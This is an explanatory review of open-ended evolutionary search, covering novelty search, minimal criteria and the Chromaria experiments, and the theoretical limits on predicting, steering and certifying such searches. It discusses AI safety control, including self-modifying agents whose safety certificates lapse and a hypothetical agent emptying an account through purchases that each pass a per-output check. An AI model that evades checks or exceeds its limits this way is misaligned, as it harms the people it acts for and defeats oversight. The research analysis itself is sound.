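# What can still steer an AI search that has no fixed objective

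## Searching without a fixed objective, and what would count as controlling the search

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new designs, behaviours or agents without a fixed score for how good each one is. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software. Its model is biological evolution, which produced flatworms, cheetahs and humans without anyone setting a target. Machine-learning researchers use the idea to look for new neural-network designs and learning algorithms, and some hope it could lead to general artificial intelligence. Formal definitions of open-endedness differ, but a common working definition is that an open-ended system continually produces novel forms.

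A designer who drops the score still has many choices to make, including where the program tries its candidates, which ones it keeps, and when it stops. Each of these choices is a lever, meaning that it affects what the search produces. Researchers disagree about how much control the levers give. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether designers can control the creativity of such systems productively and predictably, and concluded that existing experiments had not settled the question.

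### Fitness functions and deception

An ordinary evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. A candidate might be a bridge design, a computer program or the neural network that drives a robot. The search tries each candidate on the task and scores it with a fitness function. This function is the objective of the search because it fixes in advance what counts as better. High-scoring candidates become parents. The search copies them with small random changes, sometimes mixing two parents, replaces weaker members of the population with the offspring, and starts the next round. The loop involves no planning, and a change survives if it raises the score now.

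That works as long as small gains in score lead, step by step, to the result the designer wants. Sometimes they don't, because the function measures the wrong thing. *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (2020), a literature review, notes that fitness functions can carry the experimenter's preconceptions about what a solution looks like, and can leave loopholes that evolving programs exploit. A function can also measure the right thing and still lead the search away from it, which researchers call deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) loosely defines a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective will not reach it in a reasonable time. The paper compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. A score for how far apart the fingers are would penalise pushing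 them together, which is the only move that frees them.

Their standard example is a maze, which they first used in a conference paper: Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot from a start point to a goal within 400 time steps. The robot has six rangefinders that detect walls and four radar sensors that give the rough direction of the goal. The fitness function is

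f = b − d

where d is the distance from the robot's final position to the goal and b is a constant (300) that keeps the score positive. Walls do not enter into the distance. A robot stuck in a dead end just across a wall from the goal therefore scores very well, while one that has set off along the true route, which at first leads away, scores badly and leaves few offspring. The experiment used two maps. On the medium map the dead ends are tempting but the right path is not much worse. On the hard map the search has to pass through areas of far lower fitness before it can get to the goal.

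### What replaces the goal

Lehman and Stanley kept the evolutionary algorithm and replaced only the score. Their algorithm was NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. In their version, novelty search, each candidate x receives a novelty score:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x in behaviour, drawn from the current population and an archive of past candidates. The designer chooses k (15 in the maze) and dist, the measure of how much two behaviours differ. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 2, 4 and 6, the novelty score is 4. If three earlier robots had behaved exactly as x did, the score would be 0.

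In the maze, a robot's behaviour is defined only by where it ends up, so two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as behaving the same. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, initially 3.0. The program lowers the threshold by 5 per cent when 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and raises it by 20 per cent when more than four candidates enter in that span. Any candidate has a 0.1 per cent chance of entering whatever its novelty.

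The search scores each robot by its distance from what has already happened instead of its distance to the goal. Robots reproduce by stopping where few robots have stopped before, and the goal is used only to decide when to end the search. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) describes the method as a standard evolutionary algorithm with the novelty measure in place of the fitness function. That is about right, but the two scores behave differently. A fitness function always gives the same robot the same score, whereas a robot's novelty falls as more robots stop near it. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that this keeps candidates moving, first into unexplored areas and later back into explored ones that have become relatively empty.

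Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times per map, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. As a control, they also gave candidates random scores.

| What decides who reproduces | Medium map, runs solved | Medium map, average evaluations | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

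On the hard map, selecting for progress toward the goal was no more useful than selecting at random. Novelty also had an advantage outside mazes. In the 2011 article, a simulated two-legged robot walked an average of 4.04 metres when the search rewarded novelty and 2.88 metres when it rewarded distance walked, over 50 runs of each.

Others have repeated the maze result, though with less lopsided numbers in at least one case. *BR-NS* (2021) again found that distance-based robots got trapped in the dead ends while novelty search got through. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) recorded 50 successes for each method on the medium map. On two harder maps, fitness-based search never reached the goal, while novelty search reached it 23 and 14 times. The ranking therefore holds up, but novelty search's success rate of 39 in 40 does not hold in every set-up. *Novelty Search with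 Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still uses the maze as a representative benchmark and runs it with no objective at all.

Two further experiments show how much novelty search's success depended on its environment. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, so a robot could keep finding novel positions in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100, compared with 2 for fitness-based search, a difference too small to mean much. The walls had done much to steer the search. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) also generated 360 random mazes of increasing difficulty and evolved small programs to navigate them. Novelty search solved more mazes than either rival, but its success rate also fell as the mazes got harder, and no method reliably solved more than a few of those whose shortest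 path was longer than 80 squares. Ignoring a goal is sometimes a better way to reach it than pursuing it, but these results don't provide a method for reaching any goal one chooses.

Artificial-life researchers dropped the fitness function for a different reason. They thought it limited invention. Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer in which self-copying programs compete for memory. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) quotes his 1991 argument that organisms should be free to "invent their own fitness functions", since they would find ways to exploit one another that no programmer would think of. The same source adds that self-copying alone is not enough, because the system must also allow new kinds of interaction to evolve.

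In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tried to remove fitness completely, running a population of 512 digital organisms 12 times for 10,000 generations. Survival depended on physical constraints, such as an energy cost for long genomes. A regulator tightened or loosened those constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and an archive reintroduced old genotypes when novelty ran low. Evolutionary activity lasted in 7 of the 12 runs, a small sample that gives a 95 per cent interval of about 30 to 82 per cent for the success rate. Without the regulator, or without the archive, more than 90 per cent of runs failed. Even in the successful runs, the measured complexity of the organisms levelled off. Whether evolution continued therefore depended on the regulator and the archive, although neither is an objective.

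### The levers that remain

Seven kinds of setting recur across open-ended systems.

- A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition that a candidate must meet before it may reproduce or before the program keeps it.
- The archive is the store of past candidates, which the program uses to score novelty, to supply parents, or both.
- The descriptor is the list of measured features by which two candidates count as different, such as the end point of the maze robot.
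- The environment distribution is the range of tasks or worlds in which the program tries candidates, and how often each occurs.
- An interestingness model is a model, usually a language model, that judges which new tasks or results are worth pursuing.
- The compute budget is the limit on evaluations, processor time or money that a run may use.
- A post-hoc filter is a check on results after the search has produced them and before anyone uses them.

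Some systems also use a score, but in a reduced role. Quality-diversity search, for instance, keeps the best candidate found in each of many niches, so candidates compete on quality only with others in the same niche.

Without a fixed objective, a designer has less control over what the search produces. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms but were afraid to hear*, an early essay on evolutionary methods, illustrates this with the cheetah. Evolution had no goal of speed, even though the animal is so fast that it looks like the product of a search for it, and a second run under similar conditions might have produced something quite different. If a breeder does make speed the goal, the options narrow so much that a beautiful design may never appear. The fewer requirements we set, the better the surprises. A designer who wants both the surprises and some influence over what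 they are has to steer the search through levers other than a fixed objective.

### Three levels between a wish and a result

Separating what the designer wants from what the algorithm rewards makes it clearer why this should be hard. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels. The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including the unspoken condition that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

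In ordinary search, the explicit incentive nearly always matches what the designer wants. For example, you reward accuracy if you want an accurate classifier. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which creative forces will produce something the designer wanted, among many other products. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it for the sake of argument as a search for beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, doesn't include intelligence, yet intelligence appeared. People also pursue things that used to go with reproduction, like food and sex, rather than reproduction itself, and they keep pursuing them when the connection breaks. This is why obesity kills more people than starvation in rich countries and why birth control exists.

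Ecoffet and colleagues are less sure than much safety research that such gaps between levels are faults to close. They argue that much of what people value on reflection, such as justice and creativity, would be lost if humans devoted themselves to maximising their offspring. On this view, a designer might even want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. That makes the designer's position more awkward, because it means giving up a check on the agents in the hope that they will pursue something better.

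The levers act at different points along this chain. Minimal criteria, archives, descriptors, environments and interestingness models all shape the explicit incentives. The compute budget sets how long those incentives operate, and the post-hoc filter sorts the results. None of them directly sets an agent's own incentives. This matters a great deal when a search produces agents that can learn, but hardly matters in the maze, because a robot that only turns and drives has almost no aims.

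Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy rather than the designer of a product. They also mention a body that allocates research funds and the creator of an online game. A regulator can tax something to reduce it or refuse a licence to keep a firm out, but cannot say which companies will exist in twenty years. The comparison leaves open how much control the regulator has, and the evidence they collect from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. People released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, but the toads had no effect on it and wrecked local ecologies.

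### Four questions that separate control from influence

From here on, control means the ability to choose a result or a limit and make it hold with known reliability. Influence is the weaker ability to shift which results are likely, without being able to choose or guarantee one. Whether a lever gives control or only influence depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does moving the lever shift results in a predictable direction?
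2. Can the lever bring about a chosen result?
3. Can it exclude a forbidden result?
4. Does it still work as the search goes on?

Answering yes to the first question is enough to establish influence. To test this, an experimenter has to change one setting and keep everything else the same. The original maze experiment did this well, changing the score but not the algorithm or its parameters. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the same method on the archive of a self-improving agent system, comparing identical archives under different rules for which entries are eligible.

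Bringing about a chosen result requires more, because somebody has to name the result beforehand. Describing the cheetah afterward as a successful design for speed does not count. In the maze, novelty search reached a set target 39 times in 40, although the novelty score did not measure progress toward it. The robots got there because the enclosed maze limited the places where they could stop, and the goal was one of them. A designer who relied on that success rate without knowing about the walls would have wrongly expected similar results on the open map.

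Exclusion is harder to demonstrate than success because the evidence is that something didn't happen. If 40 runs produce no forbidden result, the true rate could still be about 7 per cent per run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. It also matters whether the rule forbids using a dangerous design or even trying it. A post-hoc filter may prevent its use, but only after the search has made and tried it. For some hazards, such as a controller that makes a real robot damage itself, one trial is too many. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for finding good candidates without ever evaluating bad ones.

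A lever that works for a thousand generations may stop working later, when the candidates no longer resemble those on which the designer tested it. Novelty search in the maze can run long after a robot reaches the goal, producing controllers that stop at slightly different spots. The search is still succeeding by its own measure, though nobody would find the results interesting. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying such drift by running a search for a fixed interval, forking it into copies with different random seeds, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If they end up far apart under identical settings, the settings did not decide the outcome.

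A lever counts as control only if the answer to the second or third question is yes, with a measured reliability, and the answer to the fourth is also yes. The answers to the second and third can differ. A lever may be quite good at keeping something out but useless for getting anything in particular, much as a regulator may find it easier to ban a product than to get one invented.

Some critics would say that several of these levers are objectives in another form. Hertzmann (2022), in *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting*, finds it hard to turn open-ended search into an algorithm distinct from optimization, and argues that innovators usually do have a goal, though a very high-level one, like recording a good song. *Hands-On Neuroevolution with Python* (Omelianenko, 2019), a textbook, introduces novelty search as another way to define an objective function. *Automating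 the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) scores simulations by how novel their images remain, as measured with a vision-language model, and then optimizes that score. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that judging descriptors by the quality of the agents they lead to also brings objectives back. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective describes a region of the search space to head for, while novelty favours no region and changes with whatever has come before. Their distinction seems sound for the maze, but less so for a model that has learned human taste. The four questions apply either way, because even if novelty is an objective, it doesn't specify the far corner of the maze, and someone still has to count how often the robot gets there.

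## What theory says can be predicted, steered or bounded

The theoretical literature gives good reasons to expect that an open-ended search will surprise its designers, as they want it to. Its case that they cannot control the search is weaker, and depends on whether they want to obtain a particular result or only to prevent one.

### A definition built on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the standpoint of an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as robot designs, game strategies or research papers. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t builds a statistical model of them and uses it to predict the artifact at some later time T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how far off the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both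 novel and learnable:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later time T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E stands for the average over any randomness. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be something later that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing a longer history makes later items easier to predict. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the papers in between would make each step less surprising.

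Random noise on a television screen fails the test because, once the observer has learned that every pattern is equally likely, nothing is left to discover. A television that somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels also fails, because the observer can learn nothing about the next channel from the old ones.

Novelty in this sense guarantees only that some harder artifact will come, not that every later artifact will be harder or that difficulty will grow without limit. For example, average losses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep rising but never reach 1. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a world with 25 billion task variants, whose behaviour stopped producing much novelty after about a month.

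Learnability helps the designer, because it means that watching the search makes its later output easier to predict. But Hughes and colleagues require that the observer cannot intervene, so their definition offers no means of steering the search and cannot be used to predict what an intervention would do. They treat steering separately, and say that how to direct such a system toward an objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem.

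### Why a safety certificate may not last

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, build a safety argument on this definition. They write h(A) for the harm an artifact A would do, and Rₜ(A) for the harm an observer expects from it, given everything seen up to time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if Rₜ(A) is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

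Rₜ(artifact at t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(artifact at t*) > ε.

One artifact can pass a test and a later one fail it, because later candidates may no longer resemble the ones tested. A certificate for this month's robot controllers is therefore poor evidence about next year's.

The formula describes a failure but does not show that it will happen. As written, it also misses any danger that nobody could foresee at time t, because both estimates use only what the observer knew then. Sheth and colleagues say that the corresponding failure of alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also requires some notion of human values. Nor does harm follow from novelty and learnability alone, since it enters their argument as a separate function. Sheth and colleagues also report incidents with self-modifying agents, but these are evidence about particular systems and do not follow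 from the definition.

A search can keep producing novel and learnable results with no risk of a particular harm. Suppose a program composes longer and stranger melodies but can write notes only for the white keys of a piano. Listeners might find its music novel and learnable for as long as they listened. If the only harm that mattered were a black-key note, the risk would be zero at every step.

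### Knowing the result without running the search

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove that for some systems no algorithm can determine from the code, without running it, what a search will produce and when. They assume that the system is deterministic, that each state contains everything needed to compute the next, and that a system which never cycles has infinitely many possible states. Because the algorithm is given the complete rules and starting state, the difficulty differs from chaos, in which small errors in measuring the starting state ruin the forecast. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) calls undecidability the more extreme kind of unpredictability, since it persists even when we know the initial conditions exactly.

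In this model, an organism is adapted when a short program can compute the relevant facts about its environment from the organism's state. For example, a genome might contain enough information to locate food on a grid. Formally, K(E | M) ≤ ε, where K(E | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment E from the state M, and ε is the maximum length allowed.

One of their proofs uses a system, which can be built for any computer program, that outputs a useless string s until the program halts and E from then on. Knowing when this system becomes adapted would require knowing when the program halts. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so no general method can find adaptation times either.

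Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' main theorem concerns strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity keeps reaching new highs and never falls back by much. They need this stronger definition because a program that just counts through all the numbers also produces new states forever. Their three measures of complexity all give low scores to both random and regular strings. They then show that no algorithm can list the times at which such a system is adapted to a changing environment.

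The argument is by contradiction. If an algorithm could list those times, a fixed program and the number i would be enough to describe the i-th one. Infinitely many values of i have no pattern, so at those points the description would contain no structure beyond the fixed program. Complexity would keep dropping back to a level that hardly grows, which the strong definition rules out. A partial solution does not help much, since any algorithm can identify only finitely many of the adapted states.

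Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the theorem holds for every suitable measure of complexity, but they have proved it for three measures, and they acknowledge a known algorithm that seems to count against the conjecture. Their one example of strong open-endedness cannot run on a computer, because each step would require solving the halting problem. It is therefore uncertain whether the theorem covers any search that a designer could run.

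Real computers also have finite memory. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability, but its experiments use networks of 100 on-off nodes. Each network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. If its rules are deterministic, a program could in principle answer any question about its future by working through all of them, but in practice the computation would take too long.

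A designer therefore has no general shortcut for predicting what a search will do, and can answer many questions only by running it. This makes it hard to choose a lever setting in advance to get a distant result, but it is a much smaller obstacle to setting limits.

### Unpredictable inside a fixed limit

The system in the halting proof only ever outputs s or E. Its output is therefore completely confined, even though no general method can predict when it will switch.

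The same holds on a larger scale in the networks of López-Díaz and colleagues. In networks with few connections whose nodes all update together, random switching between several sets of rules gave the highest score for sustained novelty, but the networks never left their 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

An agent can keep learning forever even if its reward stays within a range fixed at the start. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. They study an agent that repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, and ask how much information about the environment it needs to earn a given average reward. They call the environment open-ended if an agent can keep raising that amount at a steady rate. Their example has infinitely many switches, each adding a fixed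 but unknown amount to the reward, more often negative than positive. The environment is still open-ended in a variant where the reward can only be 0 or 1.

An unpredictable search is therefore not necessarily uncontrollable. Control depends on whether a designer can state the permitted set in advance and check that the search stays inside it.

Checking is impossible if the designer will accept any program. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a property, such as safety, that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and describes a way around it. A designer can start with a few components and operations that provably have the property and build only from those, as with the white-key composer. The results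 form an infinite set, and every member has the property by construction.

Melo and colleagues also describe a filter in which a judge function examines each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. This avoids testing the model on every possible input, which would take 2ᴸ checks for inputs of L bits. The filter needs a model that always halts and a judge that somebody can write down, and they expect the judge to be the main difficulty. If the model acts repeatedly as an agent, the judge may also approve every output without checking the sequence as a whole. For example, an agent could make a hundred purchases, each under the spending limit, and still empty the account.

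Self-modification makes safety harder to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after its next change to itself. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe rather than being safe. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one finite system can be checked with great effort, but argues against Melo and colleagues that this doesn't extend to whatever the system turns into. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

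That conclusion is right for a designer who allows arbitrary changes. But guarantees are still available to a designer who accepts only changes that come with a proof, or who sends every output through a check that the system cannot alter. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such methods and says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. This seems fair, and it makes the disagreement with Melo and colleagues smaller than it first appears.

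Stating the permitted set can be harder than checking it, because some definitions of open-endedness require a system to change the terms we would use to describe it. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes three levels of novelty proposed by Banzhaf and colleagues. Variation happens within a model of the system, innovation changes the model, and transformation changes the concepts from which people build such models. Variation alone does not count as open-ended. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes adjusting parameters in a fixed space from altering the space itself, as living things did when they acquired new sensors and new ways to act.

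In a search with no fixed objective, a list of permitted designs will go out of date. For example, a limit on wheel speed does not apply to a robot that evolves legs, but a limit on the energy it can draw from its battery still does, because the search cannot change the battery. Limits on things the search cannot change last longer, but they are crude. A robot can stay within its energy limit and still frighten a child.

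Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. They think designers can specify this limit formally in simple domains, but that a language model might have to estimate the risk in complex ones. Once an estimate replaces the formal rule, we can no longer work out from theory how reliable the limit is and have to measure it.

### Where novelty search goes within its limits

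A search can behave in different ways within the same limit. *Novelty search* (Doncieux et al., 2019) proposes that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. It would then be equally likely to reach regions of equal size, whatever they contain.

Novelty search can change only a candidate's genome, and genomes do not map evenly onto behaviours. In a toy problem from *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, behaviour depends on one gene through a sine wave, and a second gene sets the wavelength, so many genomes produce the same behaviour. Mutation alone would concentrate candidates in the behaviours that many genomes produce. Selecting for novelty counteracts this until candidates are spread roughly evenly across behaviours.

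Suppose we divide a maze into 2,500 equal cells, and each candidate robot is equally likely to stop in any cell, independently of the others. Each candidate then has a 0.04 per cent chance of stopping in a given cell. After 10,000 candidates, the chance that at least one has stopped there is about 98 per cent. The designer cannot make the search prefer that cell, but by waiting will very probably get a robot that reaches it.

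The same 98 per cent applies to a cell that the designer never wants a robot to enter. Covering cells evenly helps the search find unwanted behaviours as well as useful ones, so the designer has to make a forbidden behaviour impossible to reach, or the search will eventually try it.

The uniform result calls for some caution because it rests on a model of the algorithm, which Doncieux and colleagues checked for consistency on one standard experiment. They claim uniformity only in the long run and do not say how long that is. The result also requires a bounded space, because no distribution can be uniform over an unlimited one. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of their maze, novelty search nearly always missed the goal, which fits this requirement.

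How evenly novelty search explores also depends on the archive. In *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) used small analytical examples and found that poor behaviour measures and uneven mappings from genome to behaviour bias the exploration, and that the archive counteracts this bias.

The coverage is also even only in the features that the designer measures. If the designer measured a robot's final orientation instead of its position, a robot spinning on the spot could cover every orientation without leaving the start. *Agent Spaces* regards this as a serious weakness, because what the search explores then depends on the practitioner's beliefs about which behaviours matter. But it also gives the designer some control, because the choice of measure and boundaries determines what the search spreads over, though not where it ends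 up.

### How many results a lever can choose between

A designer who wants a particular result has to supply information about which one. The best-known statement of this limit is the law of requisite variety, which comes from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on the study of control in machines and living things. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety*, the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform, and a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates.

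For example, a threshold with 4 settings can select among at most 4 results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of choice. Picking one result out of 216 takes log₂ 216, or about 7.75 bits, so even a designer who knew exactly what each setting did could not use this threshold to choose freely among the 216. Four such thresholds have 4⁴ = 256 combinations, which would be enough if at least one combination led to each result and the designer knew which. In an open-ended search, the designer usually lacks that knowledge.

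The designer can also look at the search while it runs and adjust it. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* puts a ceiling on how much this helps:

ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(without feedback) + I(X; C)

ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the system's final state, and the term without feedback is the largest reduction possible when the controller does not observe the system. I(X; C) is the information the controller has gathered about the system's state. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states that each bit gathered allows at most one extra bit of control. A designer who checks in once and gets a yes-or-no answer can therefore gain at most one bit, which is enough to halve a set of equally likely results.

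Excluding a few results takes far less information than selecting one. If all of the 216 results are equally likely and 16 are forbidden, excluding those 16 takes log₂(216/200), or about 0.11 bits, compared with 7.75 bits for picking a single result. This is a reason to expect levers to be better at exclusion than at selection, provided that something can recognise the forbidden results when they turn up. The calculation doesn't include the work of writing a rule that recognises them.

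The law has exceptions. A second page on the same website, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, describes a bacterium whose only two actions are to increase or decrease its random movement. It copes with a complicated environment full of food and poisons because random movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere favourable. If favourable places became rare, those two actions would no longer be enough. Novelty search in the closed maze was in a similar position, since the walls did much of the steering. Limited control can be enough when the process tends toward good results anyway.

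## Experiments with minimal criteria

A minimal criterion doesn't rank the candidates that pass, so a robot that barely qualifies and one that qualifies easily can both have offspring. In nature, one such criterion is surviving long enough to reproduce. In software, an experimenter can choose a different criterion, make it harder or easier to meet, and see how the results change.

### A rule in place of a wall

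Novelty search had got lost when Lehman and Stanley opened the outer walls of their maze. They proposed a remedy, minimal criteria novelty search, in *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010). It adds one check to ordinary novelty search:

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
2. It checks whether the behaviour meets the criterion, for example that the robot stayed inside the maze.
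3. A candidate that fails scores zero.
4. A candidate that passes receives its usual novelty score, and the program chooses parents by these scores.

Suppose one robot stops in a rarely visited corner of the maze and has a novelty score of 6, while another wanders far into the open and would score 40. Plain novelty search would favour the second robot, but the criterion reduces its score to 0, so the first is more likely to become a parent.

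Lehman and Stanley tested the method on two maze-navigation tasks, where it found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

In an open maze, a rule that robots must stay inside largely makes up for the missing walls. But the rule only denies offspring to robots that leave; it doesn't stop them from leaving, as a wall would. Mutation keeps producing new robots that leave, and the program has to run each one to find out whether it does. A criterion of this kind would therefore act too late if the forbidden behaviour were dangerous to try even once.

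Lehman and Stanley warned that a criterion needs as much care as a fitness function, because every criterion closes off part of the search space, and a good solution may lie in that part or be reachable only through it. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) describes practical difficulties too. If no candidate in the starting population passes, they all score zero and the search is effectively random. The designer may then have to run an ordinary search, with passing the criterion as its objective, before the search without an objective can begin. And if the criterion is very strict, most mutated offspring of a passing parent will fail it, so the program wastes many of its evaluations.

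### Four levels of strictness in Chromaria

Chromaria is an artificial world in which creatures reproduce by finding a suitable place to plant themselves. Each creature has a body made of coloured pixels and a neural network that steers it. The creature senses the colours of the ground beneath and in front of it, and has a compass that gives its heading. When it tries to plant itself, the program sorts the pixels of its body, and those of the ground in its field of view, into eight colours. The program then adds up the differences between each colour's share of the body and its share of the ground, so a smaller sum means a better match. For example, if the body is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60 per cent magenta and 40 per cent blue, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

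If the match is good enough, the creature freezes in place and its body becomes part of the ground. It then joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which reproduce in turn. A creature that tries to plant in the wrong place, or never tries, leaves no offspring. Creatures don't compete to be the best match, since every creature that plants joins the queue.

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) tested different levels of strictness in this world. The required match was 95, 87.5 or 75 per cent in three groups of runs, and in a fourth group every creature reproduced whatever it did. There were 50 runs of 350,000 reproductions, and each run took five to seven days. Every run began with the same creature, which a preliminary search had found and which was certain to plant successfully.

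To measure variety, the researchers divided the possible mixtures of red, green and blue into 216 bins and counted how many the parents filled over a whole run. Every 250 reproductions, they also counted the separate clusters formed by the occupied bins. Few clusters and few filled bins together mean that the creatures all look much alike.

| Required match | Runs | Average bins filled, out of 216 | Average number of clusters |
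|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

At 95 per cent the world hardly changed. The starting creature was magenta and blue, and offspring with other colours rarely found ground that matched them. The creatures that did plant covered the ground with more magenta, blue and white, which left even fewer places for creatures that looked different. Yet in the runs with a criterion, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over time. A criterion can therefore severely limit variety even when many candidates meet it.

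Without a criterion, evolution stagnated for the opposite reason. A mutation that ruined a creature's steering, or stopped it from requesting to plant, did not reduce its chances of reproducing. Such mutations built up until no creature requested to plant, although the program would have granted any request. Many ran into walls. Since no new bodies were added to the ground, the world stopped changing in all ten runs.

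The bin count doesn't reveal this collapse, because the creatures lost variety in their behaviour while their bodies still filled every bin and varied in colour. Judged by filled bins alone, the runs with no criterion would have looked as successful as those at 75 per cent, which had the widest range of behaviours.

Changing how strict the criterion is clearly gives the designer some influence. As the required match fell from 95 to 75 per cent, the creatures became more varied, and the differences between neighbouring settings were statistically significant in at least 97 per cent of the samples. The effect was also steep, as lowering the threshold from 95 to 87.5 per cent made the number of filled bins three and a half times as large. A designer working in an unfamiliar world would have to find the useful range by trial and error.

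The threshold does not let the designer choose a colour. At 75 per cent, a designer who wanted green creatures would get them only because every colour appeared at some point. At 87.5 per cent, an average of 37.5 bins stayed empty, with a standard deviation of about 18 between runs.

The strict setting doesn't reliably exclude colours either, even though it left an average of 165 bins empty. Which bins stayed empty depended largely on the starting creature and the colours already in the world. Soros and colleagues also suggest that running the search for longer may make up for too strict a criterion. If so, colours missing after 350,000 reproductions might appear later.

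### Raising the criterion as the population improves

One way to avoid choosing a fixed criterion is to start with none and tighten it gradually. In progressive minimal criteria novelty search, Gomes and colleagues use a fitness threshold that begins at the lowest possible score, so that every candidate passes. In each generation g, the program finds v(g), the fitness score below which a chosen percentage of the population falls. It then updates the threshold m:

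m(g) = m(g − 1) + S · max(0, v(g) − m(g − 1))

S controls how quickly the threshold moves. Gomes and colleagues set S to 0.25 and used the median fitness for v. If the old threshold is 0.2 and the median is 0.6, the new threshold is 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the median then drops to 0.25, the threshold stays at 0.3 because it cannot fall. Candidates below the threshold score zero, and the rest receive their novelty scores, as before.

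One experiment tested this on a simulated swarm of robots that had to share one charging station. The task is deceptive because robots can survive a little longer by hardly moving, which raises their fitness but makes them less likely to find the station. In 10 of 30 runs, fitness-based search never did much better than its random starting population.

Novelty search did well when the program compared swarms only by their average energy and number of survivors. When it also compared how much the robots moved and how far they stayed from the station, plain novelty search spent most of its effort on new ways of moving while nearly all the robots died. With the rising threshold, the search still found the same broad range of behaviours but spent more evaluations on those in which many robots survived, and it reached significantly higher fitness over 30 runs. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014)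 reported in *PMCNS* that the method beat both fitness-based search and plain novelty search on two swarm tasks.

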